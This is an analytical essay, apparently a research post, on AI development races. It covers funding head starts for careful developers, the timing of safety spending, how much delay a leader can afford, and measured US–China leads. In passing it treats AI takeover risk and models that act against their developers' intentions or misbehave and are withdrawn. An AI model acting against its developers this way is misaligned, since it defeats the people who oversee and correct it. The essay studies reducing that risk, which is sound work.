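The models differ on whether a large advantage makes a race safer. In those of Armstrong and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues, a large advantage is the safest kind, because a developer that is sure to win is free to be careful. Both models assume that the prize is fixed, so the winner gains nothing from being even more capable. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result about large subsidies wouldn't strictly hold if developers also valued performance for its own sake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms gain from every increase in capability, so a long lead can tempt them to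 keep racing.

Their assumption is closer to today's market, where companies earn more by selling better models. A fixed prize is more realistic if one decisive invention ends the race.

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took the harm to society into account, because they would then weigh the danger more heavily against their profits. A large advantage is therefore much safer with an aligned project than with a merely commercial one. But funders can't be sure in advance which kind of developer they are funding, so they would be wise to provide a large head start in instalments and stop paying if the developer doesn't slow down when it promised to.

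The models also seem to disagree about concealment. Secrecy makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model and more dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's, mainly because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react to what they learn later. In Armstrong's model, information can lead a team that is narrowly ahead to take more risks, but it can't help anyone enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating, so each has a reason not to cheat if the other is watching. Real companies can respond too, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide.

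Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy helps when the race is close but not when one team has a large head start, because a leader that doesn't know it is far ahead won't take the extra care its lead allows. With two teams, enmity at 1 and µ at 1, a team that knows nothing about anyone's ability chooses a safety level of 0.5. If abilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1 when the gap is 0.1, but 0.8 when the gap is 0.8.

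## Should safety resources be spent early or late?

A funder who gives safety-oriented projects a head start in instalments has to decide how large the early ones should be. Early safety work has more time to produce benefits, but later work can study the systems that are actually dangerous, with help from stronger AI assistants.

### The case for each

The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the main reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind matters more, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have done more good.

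Several considerations favour starting early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more from changing course sooner. Skills and organisation improved early are useful for longer. Money and people can also multiply, and Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research must be done in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for lost years. He is least sure of this last point, because the examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most.

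He advises settling the direction and building up flexible resources first, and leaving most work on specific dangers until later. He guesses that specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He makes an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or draws other researchers into the field.

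However, Ord cited surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Members of the AI Futures Project now expect AI to automate coding fully between 2027 and 2030. A field that grows by 20 percent a year expands almost a hundredfold in 25 years, but only by 73 percent in three. If the newer forecasts are roughly right, his reasoning now favours direct work. They may be wrong, and Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, so people should plan their combined efforts around that uncertainty.

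*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this question for philanthropists. In the model, a single funder holds all the money donors have set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, and whatever it saves grows. The best spending schedule is the one that makes AGI most likely to go well, given a guess about when AGI will arrive.

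Cook and Corlouer tentatively conclude that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and up to 35 percent in some cases, such as when AGI is close and safety is hard. They estimate that funders actually spend at most 3 percent. In most cases the best schedule was 5 to 15 percent better than a default of spending only the interest, so it would raise a 40 percent chance of success to between 42 and 46 percent.

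The funder shouldn't save everything for a final rush, because returns diminish steeply within each year. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 percent more research. On that assumption, splitting a sum evenly over two years buys about 60 percent more research than spending it all in one year.

The percentages themselves deserve little weight. The model has about 40 inputs, many of them guesses, and it leaves out research funded by others and any help that AI gives to safety researchers. The estimate of available money also included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt less than a month later, which shows that savings can be lost before anyone spends them.

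### How safety knowledge builds up

Gan asks a similar question about compute, over the months of a takeoff period instead of decades. At full speed, his lab keeps the opening example's split between capability research, safety research and customers (50, 5 and 45 percent) throughout an 18-month takeoff. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers all later hazard:

monthly gain in S = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5 percent))

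hazard = (danger per month + danger per step × pace) × e^(−S)

In the first equation, raising the safety share has diminishing returns. At a share of 5 percent, the lab learns enough to halve the hazard every eight months. Quadrupling the share to 20 percent shortens that to a little over five months. At the 5 percent share, half of the learning comes from studying models the lab has already deployed, which takes no dedicated compute.

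The second equation separates two kinds of danger. A capable model is dangerous every month it runs, since people may misuse it or it may act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model is also dangerous, no matter how quickly the lab does it. Both dangers grow with capability, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the rise in capability between the start and end of the takeoff.

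Because research keeps accelerating, that second half takes only the last three of the 18 months. If the total risk is 75 percent, Gan's formulas imply an average risk of about 2 percent a month over the first 15 months and about 30 percent a month over the last three.

A regulator chooses the shares that minimize total risk, within two limits. The first is a cap on the services that customers lose, which Gan usually sets at 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The second is that the lab can't reach any level of capability more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might overtake it. The second limit makes no difference in his main cases, since no plan uses more than five and a half months of delay.

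### What an early start buys

If the lab raises its safety share to about 15 percent and keeps it there, taking all the extra compute from customers, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it uses the same service budget but does more of the safety work early, the risk falls to 51 percent. This second plan starts with over a third of all compute in safety and lowers the share in steps back to 5 percent. Most of the benefit comes from doing more safety work, and about 7 percentage points come from doing it early. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the early plan reduces it to 14 percent.

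A simpler plan does almost as well, with a risk of 52 percent. Safety gets 26 percent of compute until capability is three tenths of the way to its endpoint, and 5 percent after that. The switch comes after twelve months by Gan's formulas, so even under this front-loaded plan, safety gets the larger share for two thirds of the takeoff.

If the lab instead saved the 26 percent share for the last six months, the same formulas would give a risk of about 67 percent. Knowledge gained that late can't reduce hazards that have already passed. Customers would also lose about 15 percent of their services instead of 11.5, even though the extra safety work would last only half as long. By then the lab would have much more compute and better models, so customers would lose more services for each percentage point it takes from them.

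Better AI assistants could change this. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety work is as productive at the start of the takeoff as at the end. He proves that safety compute should never grow relative to customer compute unless safety research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive over the period. That is a minimum, and according to his formula, even the tenfold rise he assumes for capability research wouldn't be enough by itself at full speed.

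But the baseline also favours early work by assuming that learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. The lab's compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so a 5 percent share contains eight times as much compute at the end, yet it adds no more knowledge per month. If safety research also benefited from the growing amount of compute, one of the main reasons for front-loading would disappear. Together with a tenfold rise in productivity, that change could reverse the advice for much of the takeoff.

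Gan calls his numbers a "conditional scenario" because they rest on judgements about risk, not measurements. Besides the 75 percent, the AI Futures Project's worked example gives a figure of 40 percent, the group's guess at the risk if the government limited each company's risk directly. Gan treats this figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be.

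The AI Futures Project never claimed that an early pause would achieve this, so the productivity figure is a guess that depends on another guess. If a pause reduced the risk to only 50 percent, the early plan would leave the risk at 58 percent instead of 51. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff ends.

### Who should give up the compute?

Customers are worse off whether the lab takes compute from them or from capability research. In the first case, they get less service now, but new models still arrive on time. In the second, they wait longer both for better models and for the compute that research will no longer need once the takeoff is over.

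However, taking compute from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before dangerous capabilities arrive, although each percentage point taken delays the end of the takeoff by only about three days. Gan finds that when safety's share starts at 15 percent, moving a unit of compute to safety from research cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than moving a unit from customers.

The better source of safety compute therefore depends on how much customers would gain from an earlier finish. If they could use all the compute that research releases, their share would jump to 95 percent and they would lose a lot from delay, so the lab should take the safety compute from customers. If they couldn't use any of it, perhaps because the lab built it for training, they would lose little from delay, and capability research would be the better source. In the baseline, the two sources are equally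 good when the customer share after the takeoff is 63.5 percent.

A developer also gives up less by taking compute from capability research if that research already uses more than 64 percent of its compute, because losing one percentage point then slows the research less. Anthropic may be above that threshold. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share-sale filing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, although this includes free users and internal use. OpenAI was below the threshold in 2025, when research took about half of its compute.

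A larger safety effort should also take a larger share of its compute from research. Once customers have lost about 30 percent of their services, they have so little compute left that taking more becomes very costly. But if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from research no longer has an extra effect on the hazard. The lab would then spend longer with dangerous models without learning enough to make up for it.

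At the baseline budget, allowing the early plan to cut research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. With a budget six times as large, the same change lowers the risk from 30 to 21 percent.

Gan may understate the cost of taking compute from customers, because his lab's compute grows at the same rate however much it sells.

### When should a lab slow down?

The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff, because moving too fast is more dangerous then and the AI systems available by that point can help with alignment and AI governance. People may achieve more in a month with a very capable AI assistant than in several months without one.

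For this reason, the group considers fixed compute shares a poor way to slow down, although it proposes them as an interim measure. According to Gan's formulas, nearly all of the four-month delay from halving the research share comes in the first half of the climb. The second half, which carries three quarters of the danger, takes 3.3 months instead of 2.9.

Bostrom (2026) also favours a late delay, after weighing the risks of superintelligence against its benefits for people alive today. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

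Gan's results seem to favor slowing down early instead. With a large service budget, the lab he models slows down mostly at the start. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up before every later capability, and the lab spends the extra months with weak models instead of dangerous ones. But in his baseline, AI never speeds up safety research, so a late delay can't bring the benefit the AI Futures Project expects.

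The table uses his equations to compare two ways of finishing four months late. The steady cut halves the research share throughout. The late cut leaves the research share unchanged until capability is halfway to its endpoint, then reduces it to about 7 percent of compute. Safety keeps its 5 percent in both cases, and the compute taken from research goes to customers. The entries are rough calculations of the risk of catastrophe, and the speed-ups are invented.

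| Safety research in the second half | No delay | Steady cut | Late cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as before | 75 percent | 66 percent | 81 percent |
| Three times as fast | 66 percent | 56 percent | 62 percent |
| Ten times as fast | 46 percent | 37 percent | 37 percent |

If AI doesn't speed up safety research, the late cut is worse than no delay, because the lab spends seven months instead of three with its most dangerous models and learns little in the extra time. If AI triples the speed of safety research, the late cut helps, but the steady cut helps more. The two are equally good only when AI makes safety research about ten times as fast.

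The AI Futures Project's preferred system might do better than the late cut in the table, because a company that caught a model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it until the problem was fixed. Withdrawing the model would make each extra month less dangerous, but the model couldn't help with safety research while it was switched off, so the company would lose some of the benefit of waiting.

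The two views are partly compatible, because front-loading is about when to spend safety compute and the AI Futures Project's argument is about when to slow down. A lab could put a quarter of its compute into safety from the start, taking it from the compute that serves customers, and slow its capability research only near the end. The early work would make the later months less dangerous. It could also give the lab better ways to check its AI assistants' work, and the assistants' help might be worthless without them. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to try out a safety compute minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, before the takeoff begins.

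Any part of a lead that a lab uses early is unavailable later. If American companies use four months of their estimated year of slack at the start of the takeoff, they have only eight left for the end. It makes sense to save most of the lead if early experience shows that AI speeds up safety research many times over, and to use more of it at the start if the speed-up is small.

Poor security is another reason to slow down early. The AI Futures Project concedes that if rivals can easily steal or imitate a company's models, spending more time at lower levels of capability might be better, because they would have less to take.

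## What determines how large the head start should be?

A leading developer can delay early or late, but it will fall behind if its total delay exceeds its lead. The right size for a head start therefore depends on how long a careful leader can already delay without falling behind and how much delay would be worthwhile.

### The most delay a leader can afford

Suppose a careful leader enters the takeoff period L months before its rival and would finish in T months at full speed. The rival needs r times as long, so it finishes L + r × T months after the leader starts. If the leader wants to finish first, it can add at most:

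affordable delay = L + (r − 1) × T

With an initial lead (L) of 4 months and a takeoff (T) of 18 months, the leader can add 4 months if the rival is equally fast (r = 1), or 13 months if the rival takes 50% longer (r = 1.5). The rival's slowness can matter more than the initial lead because the leader benefits from it throughout the takeoff. Giving the leader a one-time head start raises L, while export controls that limit a rival's supply of chips raise r.

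Theft and distillation lower both. Suppose the rival would need 27 months on its own, but copying the leader's methods cuts this to 20. The longest delay the leader can accept then falls from 13 months to six. If spies also steal a model that puts the rival level with the leader at the start, it falls to two months.

A rival can't overtake the leader by copying, though, because once it catches up there is nothing left to copy. So r isn't fixed, and a rival that depends on copying slows down when the leader does.

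*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models this effect. In a simplified version, the leader gains one unit of capability a month. The rival is six units behind and keeps pace, gaining 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from copying. Copying closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so if the leader halts, the rival's progress slows as it catches up. It gains almost a full unit in the first month, 0.6 a month when it is three units behind, and barely more than 0.2 at the end. It takes 12 months to catch up, twice the six months by which it originally trailed.

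This would reconcile two estimates by the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. When Gan fits his full model to a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up time, copying accounts for 81 percent of the rival's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly, and in his simpler version it ranges from 58 percent for an eight-month lead to 94 percent for a four-month lead.

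In the simplified example, a theft that gave the rival half of the missing capability would cut the year to about eight months. If the leader blocked all copying, the rival would need 30 months to catch up. Better security could therefore give the leader more room to delay than any head start governments are likely to grant.

The leader could also slow down instead of halting. At half speed it would stay ahead permanently, because it would still progress faster than the rival does through its own research. But the gap would shrink until the leader could halt for only about seven months without losing its lead.

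The head start needed also depends on what counts as losing. In Gan's full model, a leader that halts for 36 months falls behind after 12 but still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. It wins because it restarts with 64 times as much compute as when it stopped, and the rival has had nobody to copy since taking the lead. A leader can therefore halt for three years if only finishing first matters, but for just one year if a rival could do decisive harm while temporarily ahead. Both figures assume a weak rival. A rival that started six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

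Copying also weakens the case for racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that sacrificing safety for speed makes sense only if an early lead turns into a lasting advantage. If rivals can copy the leader within months, the leader gains little by sacrificing safety.

### A lead as a reserve

Leaders also need a lead to enforce agreements. If two countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader needs time to notice and restart before it falls behind. Gan shows that the time available shrinks during the pause, even if the gap in capability stays the same, because both countries keep adding compute. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it starts cheating after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

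A short response time makes cheating more attractive, so the countries have to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 32.

These dates depend on invented payoffs, but they show a tradeoff in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would pause development for five years and keep several countries at similar levels of capability. Countries with similar capabilities have less reason to fear one another's lead, but also less time to respond if one cheats. Plan A would therefore need to replace the protection of a lead with either cheaper monitoring or its threat to destroy new computing power.

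### How much delay is worth having?

The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative example in which a government cap on each company's risk cuts the total risk of takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent while America stays ahead of China. The group says this would mean an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month if there were three frontier companies. It is highly uncertain about the example's inputs.

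The group doesn't show how it calculated the last figure, and the figure's footnote is about how to define a takeover. A 40 percent risk spread evenly over three companies and 18 months comes to 0.95 percent per company per month, which matches. But 18 months is the length of the takeoff without pacing, and if pacing adds a year, keeping the total risk at 40 percent allows only 0.57 percent per company per month. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk for 30 months would together have about a 60 percent chance of causing a takeover. A regulator who held the average at 1 percent for that long would lose more than half the intended benefit.

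The group would set the maximum risk for any single month above the average, because it expects the early months to be less dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) sets this maximum at about 1.6 percent per company, so that a lab has to use exactly 12 months of delay to stay under it. Labs going at full speed would exceed the limit from month 13 onwards.

The example gives two points on a curve, and we can draw the rest by making two assumptions. The first is that the fall from 75 to 40 percent takes 12 months of delay, as Gan also assumes. The second is that every month of delay reduces the remaining hazard by the same proportion, about 8 percent. With d as the delay in months, this gives:

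risk = 1 − exp(−1.386 × exp(−d / 12))

A total hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a 75 percent risk. The formula gives a risk of 75 percent when d is 0 and 40 percent when d is 12.

Delay also does harm. Suppose that each month of delay is as bad as adding half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Waiting is then worthwhile until another month would lower the risk by only half a point, which happens after about 37 months, when the risk is 6 percent. The leader in the opening example has at most 13 months to spare. At that point another month would still lower the risk by about 2.4 points, so the leader should wait the full 13 months, and a head start that added two more years would be useful.

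This is only an illustration, because both the loss from delay and the shape of the curve are invented. The table shows how the answer changes with that loss.

| Cost of a month's delay, in points of catastrophe risk | Best delay | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48 months | 2 percent |
| 0.5 | 37 months | 6 percent |
| 1 | 28 months | 13 percent |
| 2 | 17 months | 29 percent |
| 2.5 | 12 months | 39 percent |
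| More than about 3 | None | 75 percent |

A leader that can afford a year should therefore use all of it unless a month of delay costs more than about 2.5 points. The result is also fairly robust to the first assumption. If the fall to 40 percent took only six months of delay, the best total in the base case would be 23 months. If it took 24 months, the best total would be 55. (The same curve can start from a lower risk, which makes delay less valuable.)

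A more serious problem is that the curve is based on the assumption that delay produces the whole improvement. The AI Futures Project's risk limits would also push companies to choose safer designs and withdraw models that misbehave. If these measures alone reduced the risk to 55 percent, the year of delay would account for 15 percentage points of the reduction instead of 35.

### What a developer does with the time

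A one-year head start can also be worth much more than the curve shows. Gan describes a plan in which a lab puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, then follows its full-speed path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to match the original pace of capability research. If the rest goes to safety research, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, even when safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in his main scenario.

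Customers would get no service for 30 months, which Gan counts as a loss of 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Few companies could survive that long without sales unless they had public money. A funder might therefore do more good by replacing a careful developer's lost sales than by giving it a longer lead.

The less productive safety research is, the longer the lead has to be. Without any safety research, Gan's final model would be 57 times as dangerous as his limit allows, so the lab has to halve the danger almost six times. With all its compute in safety research, the lab needs at least 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. That fits within an 18-month takeoff plus a year of delay. If safety research were half as productive, the same reduction would take 34 months, and the lab would need at least 16 months of delay even if capability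 research used no compute.

### Lost benefits

The most obvious downside of delay is that people have to wait longer for any benefits of advanced AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

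His simplest calculation considers only people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching now then gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

This is hard to accept, because the same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of people with certainty so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. It also gives no weight to future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

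But the 97 percent figure is of little use for deciding how long to wait, because the calculation behind it excludes waiting. When Bostrom allows launches at different dates, the best delay depends on the initial risk and how quickly safety research reduces it. It is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the risk is low, and typically best to wait several years if it is high. Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because a short wait is enough, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little.

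We can put the curve above into his framework. If people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying every year, about 0.2 percent die each month. A month's delay then loses about 0.2 points, and the best delay is four years. The actual death toll is lower, at about 0.06 percent of the world's population a month, and would justify waiting longer. So even if we emphasise the deaths that occur during a delay, the best delay is far longer than a leader could take, at least if the initial risk is 75 percent.

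Bostrom's earlier work points towards much longer delays. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he took an impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future. He now summarises the result as showing that even very long delays can be best in theory if they lower existential risk. As an illustration, suppose a good future would last a billion years. A month's delay costs a tiny fraction of that, and the curve would recommend waiting 21 years, until the risk was one in a billion. (Nobody should trust the curve that far.)

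The two papers answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he planned to include the impersonal view but left it out for length, and that the best timing all things considered also depends on other factors.

Even on an impersonal view, delay should have some limit, because civilisation faces other dangers while it waits. If those dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilisation each year, and aligned AI would remove them, the best delay on the curve is about seven years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* explores a similar trade-off and finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI.

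The same model suggests that selfish actors should accept larger risks if they value their own survival. A developer that decides for itself how long to wait may therefore not wait long enough, even if it estimates the danger accurately.

Whether the recommended head start is four, seven or 21 years matters a great deal for a treaty, but it makes no difference for a single developer with a year to spare.

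### A worse project might win

In the affordable-delay formula, a leader that waits past a certain point loses its lead, but a real leader doesn't know exactly where that point is. Suppose the affordable delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to 24 months, and the world faces the full 75 percent risk if a careless rival finishes first. With the same curve and half-point cost, the leader does best by waiting between nine and ten months, which is less than the average affordable delay of 12 months. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 58 percent.

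If the leader could learn the size of its lead, it could use all of a long lead and avoid taking more time than a short one allows. Good intelligence about rivals can therefore substitute for some of the head start. The danger from losing also depends on how careless the rival is. If the rival were as careful as the leader, its finishing first would add no risk, and the leader could ignore the race.

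A rival can be dangerous without winning. In Gan's simulations, the global risk is 80 percent when both countries race, compared with 75 percent for the leader alone. If the rival keeps racing, limiting the leader's monthly risk or making it use older models for research reduces the leader's own risk but raises the global risk. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Compute minimums spread the delay more evenly. These results are a reason to be wary of saving most of a lead for the end, as the AI Futures Project would prefer, unless the rival slows down too.

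### Power that grows with the lead

A long lead can also give the leader too much power. A careful developer might build a system that does exactly what its owners want, and the owners could then use it to dominate everyone else. This danger grows with the lead, because a rival close behind can resist or offer people an alternative.

A lead of a given number of months also gives a larger advantage as progress speeds up. In Gan's full-speed takeoff, by the time the leader finishes, a rival four months behind has made 41 percent of the total capability gain, and a rival 12 months behind has made only 10 percent. A one-year lead would be a modest advantage in most industries, but it could be overwhelming in such a takeoff.

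However, the leader has this power only if it keeps its lead. Its final lead is roughly the longest delay it could take without being overtaken, minus the delay it took. If it could delay for 13 months and used nine for safety, it would finish about four months ahead. Using the lead for safety work therefore makes the leader's systems safer and the leader less dominant, whereas a developer that accepts a head start and keeps racing increases the danger from both its systems and its dominance. This strengthens the case for taking the advantage away from a developer that doesn't slow down.

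The safety benefit of winning may depend on the winner's power. In Gan's model, a 24-month pause by both countries reduces the global risk to 7 percent if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example through a "defensive intervention". If the other country continues its takeoff, the risk is 79 percent. The other country does less safety research than the leader, so the world remains in danger until it finishes too.

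Supporting a head start because the winner could stop careless rivals means relying on the concentration of power that others fear. The alternative is to make the rivals safer, which would make winning less important. The leader could share its safety methods, or both countries could agree to do the same safety research.

The power at stake also gives rivals a reason to race. In Gan's example, each country values control over the future four times as much as everything else it gains from survival, though he says there is no evidence for that ratio. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses expects a payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.5 from cooperating. If control were worth only as much as everything else, his formulas would give 0.8 for secretly advancing and 1.15 for cooperating, so neither country would be tempted to break the pause. A leader that credibly promised to share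 control could make its lead less threatening and might need a smaller one.

No published estimate seems to express the danger of concentrated power in points of catastrophe risk. Even with such an estimate, the half-point penalty in the base case couldn't properly include this danger, because delay reduces it if the leader uses up its own lead but increases it if a less accountable rival gains time to win.

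### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, starts from how much political will there is and asks how much time that would buy:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which allows ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
- In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety. It then hands the work over to AI systems quickly, before its methods are polished.
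- In Plan D, the company's leaders do little, and a small team inside it works with limited compute.

He adds a Plan E, with almost no dedicated effort. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. He tentatively estimates about 45 percent for Plan D. *The current bottleneck is political will* likens Plan D to today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures.

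These numbers suggest that the curve above overstates how quickly delay reduces risk. On the curve, the risk falls from 75 to 7 percent in about three years, while Greenblatt associates that level of risk with ten years of delay. If the whole difference between Plans E and A came from those ten years and the curve kept the same shape, one year would reduce the risk only from 75 to 64 percent. With a loss of half a point for each month of delay, the best delay would be more than five years, so a leader should still use all the time it has. But delay would stop being worthwhile if the loss were more than about 0.9 points a month, compared with 3 points on the original curve. A serious chance of losing to a careless rival could easily cause a loss that large.

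The 30-point difference between Plans D and E comes from a few people and some compute rather than years of delay. If Greenblatt is even roughly right, a funder should make sure every leading company has a capable safety team before paying for a longer lead. He also thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the people inside the companies matter most.

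## How large are today's leads, and are they spent on safety?

Greenblatt's Plan C depends on a leading company being two to nine months ahead and using that time for safety. In 2026 the best American models were roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but the leading American companies were often only weeks ahead of each other. These companies have used some of their lead time for safety, mostly after accidents.

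### How to measure a lead

The usual way to measure a lead is to find when the leader's models were as good as the follower's best model is now. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) and found the last date on which the world's best model wasn't significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

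The result depends on what counts as significantly better. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If catching up instead requires a higher actual score, the average lag is six months.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released its open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Closed models had passed that score on 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model came out, so a lag measured on release day is shorter than the average lag.

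The official US estimate comes from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. On 1 May CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of solving a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

The function σ turns the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty into a probability of success, which is 50 percent when the two are equal. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from which models solved which tasks. It then rescales abilities so that every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's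 model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, because the company chose different tests. In three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100 percent. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent. A company can't prepare its models for questions it has never seen, so the unpublished test is better evidence. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which suggests that its four-month figure is too low.

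The lag varies between Chinese models and between skills. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), this open model, released in June, matched an American model from about six months earlier overall and one from about four months earlier on cyber tasks.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks. The lag was nearly seven months on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

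All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower will need the same amount of time to reach the leader's present level only if it progresses as fast as the leader did, and AISI warns against assuming this. In April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever observed, and its results don't show whether open models will repeat them.

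### Has China already caught up?

In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at programming the visible parts of websites. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) described a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven Chinese and American models built an online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, but Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Kimi K3 $11.91.

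A task that nearly every model can do is useful for comparing prices but can't show which model is ahead. Harder tasks still showed a lead. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at developing cyberattacks. CAISI gives its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability a wider margin of error than usual because it is based on a single set of 41 tasks.

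The harder tasks are more relevant to how long a careful developer can delay. A rival that can build a good website cheaply may win customers, but the danger comes from models that can attack computer systems or automate AI research.

Later figures are in the same range. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could push Chinese models up to nine months behind. Ahmed's figure is a prediction, and the measurements use tests too different to show whether the lead is growing.

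### Leads between companies

Epoch AI's scores also show how long a company stays ahead of all its competitors. The table lists models that took first place between August 2025 and February 2026 and how long another company took to release a model that scored at least as high.

| Model | Company | Release | Score | Time until another company matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 weeks |
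| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 2 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 2 weeks |

Even the order of these models is uncertain. The later ones are about a point apart, while the margin of error for Gemini 3.1 Pro spans ten points. The best score rose by about a point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so an error of a few points could change an estimated lead by months. The scores support Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leading American company slowed down on its own for half a year, another would probably overtake it before a Chinese company caught up.

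These leads are also measured using only released models. Epoch AI points out that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A company with a much better unreleased model is further ahead than its public score suggests. Public scores have probably understated Anthropic's lead more since November, when it paused the general release of its new advanced models. If the company keeps improving them internally, its real lead will grow even as its public lead shrinks.

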